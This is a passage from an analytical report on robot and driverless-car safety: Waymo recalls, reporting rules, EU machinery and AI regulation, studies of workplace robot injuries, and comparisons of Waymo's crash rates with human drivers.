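His main recommendation is still good. He wanted Waymo to treat stopped school buses as outside its operational design domain until it had proved the problem was solved. Waymo could have avoided bus routes at pick-up times, which would have disrupted its service less than a complete stop during the hours the district named. It has restricted its cars this way for other hazards. After cars drove into standing water, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix, and all affected cars had the interim update by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA (2026).

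Such a restriction protects people only while it lasts. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because some had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). NHTSA's letter about the recall says Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed new software. By October the cars were on freeways again, and between October and 9 November they had 11 more incidents in closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that California banned Waymo from its freeways and that the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo still had no final fix on 30 November.

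### Injuries at work and at home

The school-bus investigation could at least start from a known car, company and software version. Records of other robot injuries often lack even the fact that a robot was involved. These are the main American reporting duties:

| | Driverless car | Robot at work | Robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The car's maker or operator | The injured worker's employer | The maker, importer or seller |
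| What they must report | Crashes above the order's thresholds | Deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes | Information that points to a dangerous defect |
| Deadline | Five days if serious, otherwise monthly | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the rest | 24 hours |
| Does the report identify a robot? | Yes | Only if the description mentions it | Usually, from the product's name |

Many employers must also keep a log of injuries that need more than first aid. But the employer's duty depends on how badly the worker was hurt, not on what the robot did, so near misses and most bruises go unreported. Someone injured by a robot at home has no duty to tell anyone, so the maker may never learn of the injury.

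The records are also hard to search. Investigators in Washington State had no standard codes for robot injuries, so they searched injury records for keywords and relied on reports from inspectors (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*).

One of their cases closely resembles the hypothetical accident with the shelf carrier. In 2015 a driverless forklift at a water-bottling company stopped and sounded an alarm because a piece of plastic was in its way. A 45-year-old worker apparently bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove it, outside the area the sensor covered. When the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed automatically, and the forks came down and crushed him. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone cleared an obstruction. The investigators recommended training and spot checks,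 but a forklift that stayed still until somebody restarted it would have protected a worker who forgot the instructions.

The company called the machine a "laser guided vehicle", so a search for "robot" could easily miss this death. The same search could also return injuries that don't belong in a count of autonomous robots, such as the Washington team's other two cases, which involved "demolition robots" that a worker steered by remote control. Adding a box to the injury form to record whether a machine was moving under automatic control would solve much of this problem and cost very little.

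### Laws that require risk assessment

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and design it accordingly, much as ISO 12100 describes. The assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in ways the manufacturer intended. The regulation covers factory and warehouse robots, but not cars, which have their own approval rules, or household appliances covered by EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment, such as robot vacuum cleaners with Wi-Fi.

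Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an outside body must examine safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This rule applies if such a model decides when the shelf carrier stops for people, but not if a conventional scanner does. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't cover a network that stops learning before sale. That reading would exempt many of the models most likely to miss a person in a yellow vest.

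The regulation also requires certain software-based safety systems to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, which should help investigators. A "substantial modification" to a machine requires a new assessment, but the definition excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. A routine update that unexpectedly made a robot more dangerous might therefore not require one.

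The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks (including those from misuse), test the system against metrics chosen in advance, and revise the assessment using data from operation. These duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to take machinery out of the Act's direct scope and let the European Commission add AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation instead. Makers of factory and warehouse robots therefore need to prepare for January 2027, when that regulation starts to apply.

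China's Work Safety Law requires businesses to grade their safety risks, including those from robots, and control them accordingly. No general US law requires manufacturers to assess a robot's risks before selling it, though employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. States can add their own rules. Since the end of May 2026, Texas has required driverless-car companies to certify in writing, before carrying passengers, that their vehicles can obey traffic law.

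## Evidence from workplaces: injuries and deaths involving robots

Safety laws and standards are worthwhile only if fewer people get hurt. For robots at work, how often robots injure workers is a separate question from whether workplaces with robots have fewer injuries overall. Suppose a robot takes over lifting that used to injure six workers a year, and crushes one worker's hand in its first year. Injuries have fallen by five, but a proper guard might have prevented the hand injury.

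### How often robots hurt workers

Like the investigators in Washington State, researchers usually have to find robot injuries by searching accident descriptions for keywords. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the government's census of fatal work injuries, which combines death certificates, news reports and official investigations. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, used the severe injury reports that employers send to the federal safety agency, OSHA. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the claims of a state-run insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Their search found 2,399 claims that might involve robots, and reviewers confirmed 1,076 of them by reading the descriptions.

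| | Deaths | Severe accidents | Ohio claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Layne | Sanders and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
| Years | 1992–2017 | 2015–2022 | 2001–2020 |
| Total | 41 | 77 | 1,076 |
| Average per year | 1.6 | 10 | 54 |
| Share involving mobile robots | 17% | 30% | 6% |

More than 5,000 Americans die of work injuries in a typical year, so robots account for a tiny share of the deaths. The true numbers are higher than those in the table. Layne thinks he missed some deaths because his search left out terms such as "AMR", for autonomous mobile robot. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026) cites estimates that administrative databases miss up to 70% of injuries.

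The Ohio total also includes many injuries that robots didn't inflict. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth were for slips, trips and falls. In at least 202 cases the robot had no power. Most injuries were minor, and 85% of claimants missed a week of work or less. Suresh and colleagues class three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative", but that category includes ordinary welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't show that modern force-limited robots caused most of the injuries.

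None of the three studies could divide injuries by the number of robots or the hours people spent near them, but the death counts allow a rough inference. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of his period and 22 in the second. Meanwhile, the number of robots grew. *Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an eightfold rise in robots per American manufacturing worker over three decades. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell substantially. The real fall may be larger, because accident descriptions became more detailed, which should have made later deaths easier to find. But modern robots may also have fewer people working around them, which could explain part of the fall.

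### Accidents inside the fence

In 32 of the 41 deaths, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. Seventeen descriptions specify the maintenance task, and in 12 of them the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, jobs that bring people inside the guards.

Four of the cases below come from Layne, and the last, which was not fatal, comes from Suresh and colleagues. The detail about the pole comes from OSHA's *Robotics*.

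| Accident | Protection that failed |
|---|---|
| In 1979, an arm that retrieved parts at a car plant hit a worker and kept working; nobody found the worker for 30 minutes | Nothing stopped the arm when a person came within reach |
| In 1984, a worker entered a die-casting robot's cell, and the robot pinned the worker against a steel safety pole | The worker had not cut the power, and the pole left no room to escape |
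| A light sensor tripped by accident, and a robotic platform struck a worker | The power was on, so a stray signal could start the platform |
| A worker climbed onto a robot to look for tools, and the moulding machine began its next cycle | The power was on, and the machine could restart by itself |
| A worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand | The worker had to put his hand near the wheel to make the vehicle safe |

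The usual precaution is lockout, in which a worker switches off the power and padlocks the switch so nobody can turn it back on. It works if people do it every time. Suppose a robot jams five times a shift, and clearing each jam takes 30 seconds, but locking out and restarting the robot takes ten minutes. Lockout then takes 50 minutes a shift, and someone will eventually skip it. Layne recommends strict lockout, but better design would help more. Engineers can reduce the number of jams, let workers clear them from outside the fence, or fit a gate key that comes free only when the power is off and that the worker carries inside.

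Robots also cause severe nonfatal injuries. Sanders and colleagues found that stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. They call for guards and for collision-avoidance systems that detect individual hands and feet. A scanner that reliably detects a person standing nearby can still miss a hand reaching into a gripper.

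### Do Ohio's falling claims show that standards work?

Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for eight days or more fell by 61%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that this is "perhaps" evidence that robot safety standards reduce injuries. For that to follow, five things would have to be true:

1. The number of claims measures robot injuries consistently over the 20 years.
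2. Workers' exposure to robots did not fall.
3. Robot injuries fell by more than other injuries.
4. The fall came after the standards, in plants that applied them.
5. Nothing else that changed at the same time explains it.

The claims may not be comparable from year to year. Each description is only one to three sentences long, and as robots became ordinary, the people writing them may have stopped mentioning the robot or started using a product name. Most very large employers insure themselves and are missing from the data. If a car maker with hundreds of robots switched to self-insurance, its claims would disappear without anyone being safer. Hiring more temporary workers could also make manufacturing look safer, because the insurer counts their claims under services even if they work in a factory. This is a smaller problem, since service claims rose only from 6 to 8 while manufacturing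 claims fell from 68 to 23.

Exposure to robots probably did not fall, since there were many more robots in 2020 than in 2001, and this is the best reason to think that robots became safer. But the number of robots doesn't measure how many hours people spent near them, and American factories employed about a quarter fewer people by 2020. The year 2020 is also an awkward end point, because car plants closed for part of that spring during the pandemic.

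Other factory injuries fell about as fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 8.1 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time manufacturing workers in 2001 and 3.1 in 2020. Because manufacturing also lost jobs, total factory injuries fell by about 70%, compared with a 66% fall in robot claims from Ohio's factories. A change to the recording rules in 2002 makes the national comparison inexact. Robot claims may have fallen mainly for the same reasons as injuries on other machines. But the number of robots grew, so keeping pace with the general decline would still be an achievement.

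The timing of safety standards is little help in judging whether they reduced harm. Suresh and colleagues mention standards or updates from 1999, 2006, 2011, 2012 and 2016, so almost any steady decline would seem to follow one of them. They also had no information on which plants applied the standards, and a new edition does little to make robots already in use safer.

Other explanations are possible. Suresh and colleagues credit better technology as well as standards. They also cite research from developing countries in which injuries rose in the first years after robots arrived and then declined, so experience may matter. The larger fall in long absences could mean that injuries became milder, as we would expect from force limits, or that employers brought injured workers back sooner on light duty. Only about eight claims a year involved long absences, so the 61% depends on few cases.

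Better safeguards probably account for some of the fall in Ohio, but these data can't show how much. Researchers could test this better by comparing types of injury in the same claims. Robot standards should do much more to prevent people from being hit or crushed than to prevent back strain, so if the standards are responsible, contact injuries should have fallen faster than strains. Researchers could also compare claims involving powered robots with those involving unpowered ones.

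### Do workplaces with robots have fewer injuries?

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied injury rates at American workplaces from 2005 to 2011. They used about 445,000 yearly records, mostly from larger workplaces in hazardous industries. They didn't know which of these workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local area's exposure from the industries it had in 1990:

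exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

Suppose 10% of an area's jobs are in car-making, and car makers nationwide increase from 60 to 80 robots per 1,000 workers. The area's exposure then rises by 0.1 × 20, or 2 robots per 1,000 workers, regardless of how many robots its own factories bought.

An American industry might buy robots while it is modernising its plants or losing business, and either could change its injury rate, which makes the effect of the robots hard to isolate. Gihleb and colleagues therefore used only the part of American robot growth that they could predict from robot growth in the same industries in nine European countries. This should exclude changes specific to the United States, but not a change that made an industry both safer and more automated everywhere.

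An increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year, a fall of 16%. The actual increase over the period was 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers, which would correspond to about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers a year. Two checks support the result. The effect came from manufacturing, where most robots are, and areas that later gained more robots had not already been getting safer in the late 1990s.

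Injuries that kept people off work did not clearly fall. The estimate was a rise of 0.13 per 100 workers, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Allowing for the usual margin of error, robots could have reduced these injuries by at most about 6%. Gihleb and colleagues cite doubts about how accurately employers report these injuries, but the benefit seems to have been mainly a fall in injuries that led to treatment, lighter duties or a transfer to another job.

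### Replacing dangerous work is not the same as making robots safe

Injuries per worker can fall when a robot takes over a dangerous job, even if nobody manages the robot's own risks well. Suppose a factory has 10 welders who suffer 2 injuries a year and 90 other workers who suffer 4.5, a rate of 6.5 injuries per 100 workers. Robots then replace the welders, who leave. The other 90 workers still suffer 4.5 injuries a year, so the rate falls to 5.0 although nobody's job has become safer. If the robots were badly guarded and injured one of the remaining workers every two years, the rate would be about 5.6, still below the original 6.5.

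Gihleb and colleagues found signs of this kind of change. In areas with more robots, the share of workers in very physically demanding occupations fell by about 6%. Replacing dangerous work is a legitimate way to reduce risk, and ISO 12100 ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it. But this finding isn't evidence that speed limits, runtime monitors or safety cases prevent robots from hurting people. To show that, researchers would have to compare well-managed robots with badly managed ones doing the same work.

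### Later studies disagree about serious injuries

Most later studies also link robots to fewer injuries. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) summarises an Italian study that found fewer fatal and nonfatal accidents, and a South Korean one that found fewer compensation claims per worker, with the largest falls in permanent disability. In *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic report that a 10% increase in robots in European manufacturing was associated with 1.96% fewer injuries but only 0.066% fewer deaths. Among industries, the benefit appeared only in high-tech ones. In Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*, they attribute the benefit to the automation of hazardous tasks, newer equipment, better ergonomics and training.

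Luo, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Robots as guardians*, report a much larger effect in China. A standard increase in robot exposure was associated with 0.100 fewer accidents per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 0.122. Robots are unlikely to be the only cause of such a large effect. VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* divides the improvement into safer jobs, moves to safer occupations and people leaving work. The last of these reduces injuries only because fewer people are working, which few would count as a safety success.

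*Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* also summarises a Norwegian study, which found that workers took more sick leave after manufacturers adopted robots. Routine manual workers had more muscle and joint problems, and maintenance technicians had more injuries. The rise in technicians' injuries is consistent with the American deaths, so robots may make repair work more dangerous even if they make production work safer.

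Ang and colleagues found that for every 10% increase in robot exposure in the United States, nonfatal injuries fell by 0.9% but deaths rose by 1.3%. They estimate that between 1996 and 2010, robots prevented about 33,000 nonfatal injuries and added 42 deaths each year. Robots hitting people can't explain most of those deaths, because Layne found fewer than two deaths of this kind a year. His search would have had to miss more than 95% of them for them to account for all 42. Robots could have pushed workers into more dangerous jobs elsewhere, or the estimate could reflect other differences between the 33 states in the study. The increase in deaths needs confirmation, especially since the European and Chinese studies found fewer deaths.

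### Amazon warehouses with and without robots

Research on robot safety has concentrated on manufacturing and paid much less attention to warehouses, according to *Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health*. One exception is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023), which found 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones at warehouses with robots. The warehouses belonged to Amazon, and "severe" injuries were those that made someone miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, often led to lighter duties (George Mason University, *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, 2025).

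The team attributes at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times those at other sites. The robot does the walking and heavy lifting, and the worker repeats the remaining movements more often. A risk assessment that covered only collisions would miss this harm.

Some of the difference could also come from how managers assign work to injured employees. If robotic sites have more light work available, a worker with a sprained wrist might stay on light duty there but be sent home from an ordinary warehouse. The sprain would then count as severe only at the ordinary warehouse. This is less likely to explain a fall in broken bones.

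If severe injuries fall by 40% and the rest rise by 77%, total injuries rise when non-severe injuries were originally more than about half as common as severe ones. Amazon reports that in 2022 both its total injury rate and its rate of injuries that led to lost work time were lower at robotic sites, but gives no figures. Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon's 'Safe' New Robot Won't Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, an article republished by a coalition of labour unions, describes company records from 2016 to 2019 in which serious injuries were more common at robotic sites. Amazon may have improved by 2022, or the two comparisons may define injuries differently. Publishing injuries, hours worked and picking rates for every site would help settle the question.

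### Testing a particular safeguard

The most useful evidence for risk management would come from comparing injuries before and after companies fit a particular safeguard, with similar workplaces as a control. None of the injury studies described here does this. Sanders and colleagues call research on typical robot accidents "sparse" and say this hinders evidence-based safety strategies. Suresh and colleagues cite a review of 63 case studies in small manufacturing firms, but those firms introduced robots to make manual work safer, so this evidence is again about replacing dangerous work.

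*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes laboratory experiments in which a German research centre fitted sharp tools to a light robot arm and ran it with and without collision detection. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. Such experiments can show whether a safeguard limits the damage from a collision, but not how often collisions happen in a factory or whether workers switch the safeguard off.

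Field studies are slow because serious robot injuries are rare. Ohio had 144 claims in 20 years, or about seven a year, from workers caught in or crushed by equipment. Even if half the state's plants fitted a new interlock that halved these injuries, researchers would need about 13 years of claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get an answer much sooner by logging how often people enter a robot's cell with the power on. This is an indirect measure of injury risk, but the behaviour preceded many of the deaths.

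### Humanoids

Evidence about robots at work still comes mostly from conventional industrial and warehouse machines, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. The three American counts end in 2017, 2020 and 2022, before companies used many humanoid robots, so they can't show how often humanoids injure people.

The older accidents are still relevant in that humanoids will also jam, drop things and need repairs. A technician standing next to a humanoid may not be able to cut its power without making it fall.

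Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids have worked 65,000 hours behind barriers. That is too few for a comparison with human workers, who would suffer about one recorded injury in that time at the 2020 rate for American manufacturing. To make later comparisons possible, companies should record every injury and unplanned contact, along with the hours their humanoids spend within reach of people, counted separately for normal work and repairs.

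## Evidence from roads: crash rates of driverless cars

Most companies don't publish how long their robots spend near people, so outsiders can't calculate injury rates. Waymo, however, publishes how far its taxis drive with nobody in the driver's seat, and federal rules require it to report their crashes. Researchers can therefore calculate the taxis' crash rate and compare it with human drivers'.

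### Building a fair comparison

From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles on public roads and had 372 reported crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was almost twice as high, but the two counts cover different things.

For most of that period, Waymo had to report any physical contact. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes damage above a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. A fair comparison uses the same kind of crash for both, such as crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

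NHTSA estimates that people also fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Police records therefore include only about 68 of every 100 injury crashes, so analysts can correct the human injury-crash rate by multiplying it by 100/68, or about 1.47.

The human benchmark also has to reflect the mix of roads the driverless cars use. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. The benchmark for a driverless taxi that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. If human drivers do only a quarter of their driving downtown, their citywide average is 3, and comparing the taxi with that average would make it look worse than it is.

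Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they use different units. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human benchmark has to count vehicles too. According to Waymo, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

### Waymo's figures to June 2026

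Waymo's published figures use the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from federal reports and built human benchmarks from police records for the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

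In September 2026, Waymo extended the analysis to the end of June, by which time the cars had driven 271.3 million miles. These are the rates for crashes in which anyone was injured, inside or outside the Waymo car:

| Area | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
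| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. The benchmark includes the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the difference 74%, so the result doesn't depend on it.

The cities' percentages differ mostly because the benchmark varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's own rate varies little.

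Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common, with about 3 against an expected 58. Because there were so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% through chance alone. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report, so the count may rise.

Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. On these figures, the positive risk balance did not come at the expense of pedestrians or cyclists. Rear-end collisions had the smallest percentage reduction, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169.

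### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal crash records for all driverless-car companies from mid-2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash (in one, a parking gate hit the car). They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

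Researchers read all 736 crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, 64 of which happened with nobody in the driver's seat.

Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 221,992 million miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75% lower. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, because the human count is so large.

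| Area | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had 2, which is 4% more than the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. If Waymo had had 1 crash instead, the figure would have been 48% fewer.

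Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives 67%, almost the same as the pooled figure. Pooling the cities could have distorted the total because Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix, where people crash most.

The weakest step is the judgement about which crashes someone would have reported. The researchers set aside 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human one only if they were wrong about 139 of those, which is hard to believe. They also checked their judgements against the records and found signs of police involvement in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of those they marked "maybe" and 16% of those they set aside. Across all companies, that makes roughly 180 crashes with police involvement, close to the 159 they counted.

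Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, based on 14 crashes. Another seven crashes involved injuries of unknown severity, or possibly none. If all seven injured someone, the reduction would still be about 72%. Waymo had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to determine the risk to them. Its rate for these crashes was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below to nearly four times as high.

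### Why San Francisco shows both 35% and 90%

Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the institute reports 35% fewer crashes. Much of the gap comes from counting different crashes. The 35% covers every crash a driver would report to the police. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues counted 5 for Waymo in 16 million miles, or 0.31 per million miles, which is 76% lower than the human drivers' rate of 1.28.

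The 35% reduction may also be an underestimate. In the institute's San Francisco data, 53% of human drivers' crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because fewer minor crashes in San Francisco reach police records, not because fewer happen. The missing crashes lower the human rate, while Waymo's minor crashes are still counted. The estimate is also imprecise, since 25 crashes are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

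The remaining gap, from 76% to 90%, comes from the difference in benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the institute's 1.28. Correcting for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of 1.47. Geography probably explains most of the rest. The institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo's covers the city and gives most weight to the areas where its taxis drive most.

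Waymo counts any alleged injury when it defines an injury crash, which raises its own rate. A sceptic could therefore compare Waymo's higher rate (0.67) with the institute's lower benchmark (1.28), which gives 48% fewer injury crashes, or 64% with the correction for unreported ones. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because it sets downtown driving against suburban driving, but it shows that the evidence for a reduction is stronger than the evidence that the reduction is 90%.

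### Company data and average drivers

Waymo employees wrote the company's studies, so outside checks are important. The crash counts come from compulsory federal reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The institute's study reached a similar conclusion using a different method, but it isn't fully independent because it relies on Waymo for the mileage, and two of its three authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. Still, Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to hide a crash rate as high as that of human drivers.

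The benchmark of average drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so beating it is a modest achievement. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* argues that robotaxis should instead be compared with how well people can drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

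Sober drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's rate, and they can't prevent every crash, because others run into them. There is better evidence about the effect of newer cars, which have more safety features. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

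Which human drivers to compare driverless cars with depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the people who drive there now, including drunk drivers. Someone judging whether a particular crash was avoidable should ask what a careful driver would have done.

### Empty cars, easy roads and too few deaths

Empty cars can lower Waymo's injury rate because they have no occupants to injure. In the institute's data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Electrek misread this share of crashes as a share of miles driven. An injury was reported or possible in 6 of the 31 crashes with empty cars and in 15 of the other 33. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about two-thirds below the human rate. Airbags also deploy in empty cars,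 and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less common for Waymo than for human drivers.

Both comparisons exclude freeways for human drivers as well as for Waymo. This is fair, but neither provides evidence about freeway driving, where Waymo's cars have since entered closed lanes. Slow streets are harder to account for. In the institute's study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo mostly drives on slow streets, its crashes will tend to be milder. Researchers can't adjust for this without mileage for each speed limit.

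Waymo's main benchmark puts the company at a disadvantage because it doesn't adjust for the hour of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo says the share of its driving done overnight is about four times the average driver's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Night driving may also explain why 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which Electrek found surprising for cars with radar and laser scanners.

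Waymo's fleet has had 183 injury crashes, enough to measure its injury crash rate to within about 15%. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo has driven only about 0.004% as many miles as Americans drive in a year, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. But the precision of the rate depends on the number of crashes, not on Waymo's share of American driving.

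The objection is right about deaths, however. Human drivers in the institute's four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six over their 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, but up to three could have been fatal, since it has three known crashes with serious injury or death. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles was for a fleet with no deaths. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely, but Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to prove it.

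### Harm that never becomes a crash

A car can endanger people without crashing, for example by passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance, and crash rates don't include these incidents. Waymo also leaves out crashes that involve no contact with its car, such as when another driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a tree. Police records generally don't count the untouched car either, so the comparison is consistent. But if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than human drivers do, they may cause more of these crashes, and neither count would show the difference.

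More traffic could also cancel some of the benefit. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so it could drive 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. That allows for many empty trips, but a taxi ride that replaces a bus journey adds a car to the road without taking a human driver off it.

### Does the record show that risk management works?

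At least four explanations compete for the credit for Waymo's low crash rate:

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensors and driving software | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections | Companies with different sensors on the same streets |
| Cautious routes | Rates stayed low as the service expanded | The same software on old and new routes |
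| Remote help | Waymo says it helped the service grow safely | Companies whose cars ask for help often and rarely |
| Staged release | No public crash data | Companies that update a few cars first and companies that update all at once |

The evidence on routes is the most useful. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its results held up after it added airports and more complex areas. In Atlanta, which has its own road layouts, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles. Easy original routes therefore can't fully explain the results, though Waymo still chooses where and when to expand.

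Staged release is much harder to assess, because its successes are bad versions that never reached most of the fleet. If a faulty update tripled the injury crash rate, from 0.67 to 2 per million miles, and went unnoticed for two weeks, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 11 extra injury crashes. If only 5% of the cars had the update, there would be about half an extra crash on average. But those cars would have a 45% chance of no injury crashes in the two weeks, so the company would need other signs, such as hard braking, to notice the fault. Waymo could provide evidence by publishing how many versions it stopped at each stage, and why.

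The overall crash rate is also an imprecise measure of risk management, because a company can have an excellent average and still miss a dangerous fault. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would make each estimate less certain. The August 2025 update that made cars pass school buses caused no reported collisions, so it would not have shown up in the crash rate.

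### Other companies

Comparing companies would help separate the explanations, especially if two of them drove the same streets with different methods. Cruise and Waymo both drove in San Francisco in 2023, but the federal records don't include Cruise's mileage, so we can't calculate its crash rate from them. Teoh and colleagues counted 32 police-reportable crashes in the city for Cruise's driverless cars. With that many crashes, Cruise would have had to drive about 13 million miles in the area to match the human rate.

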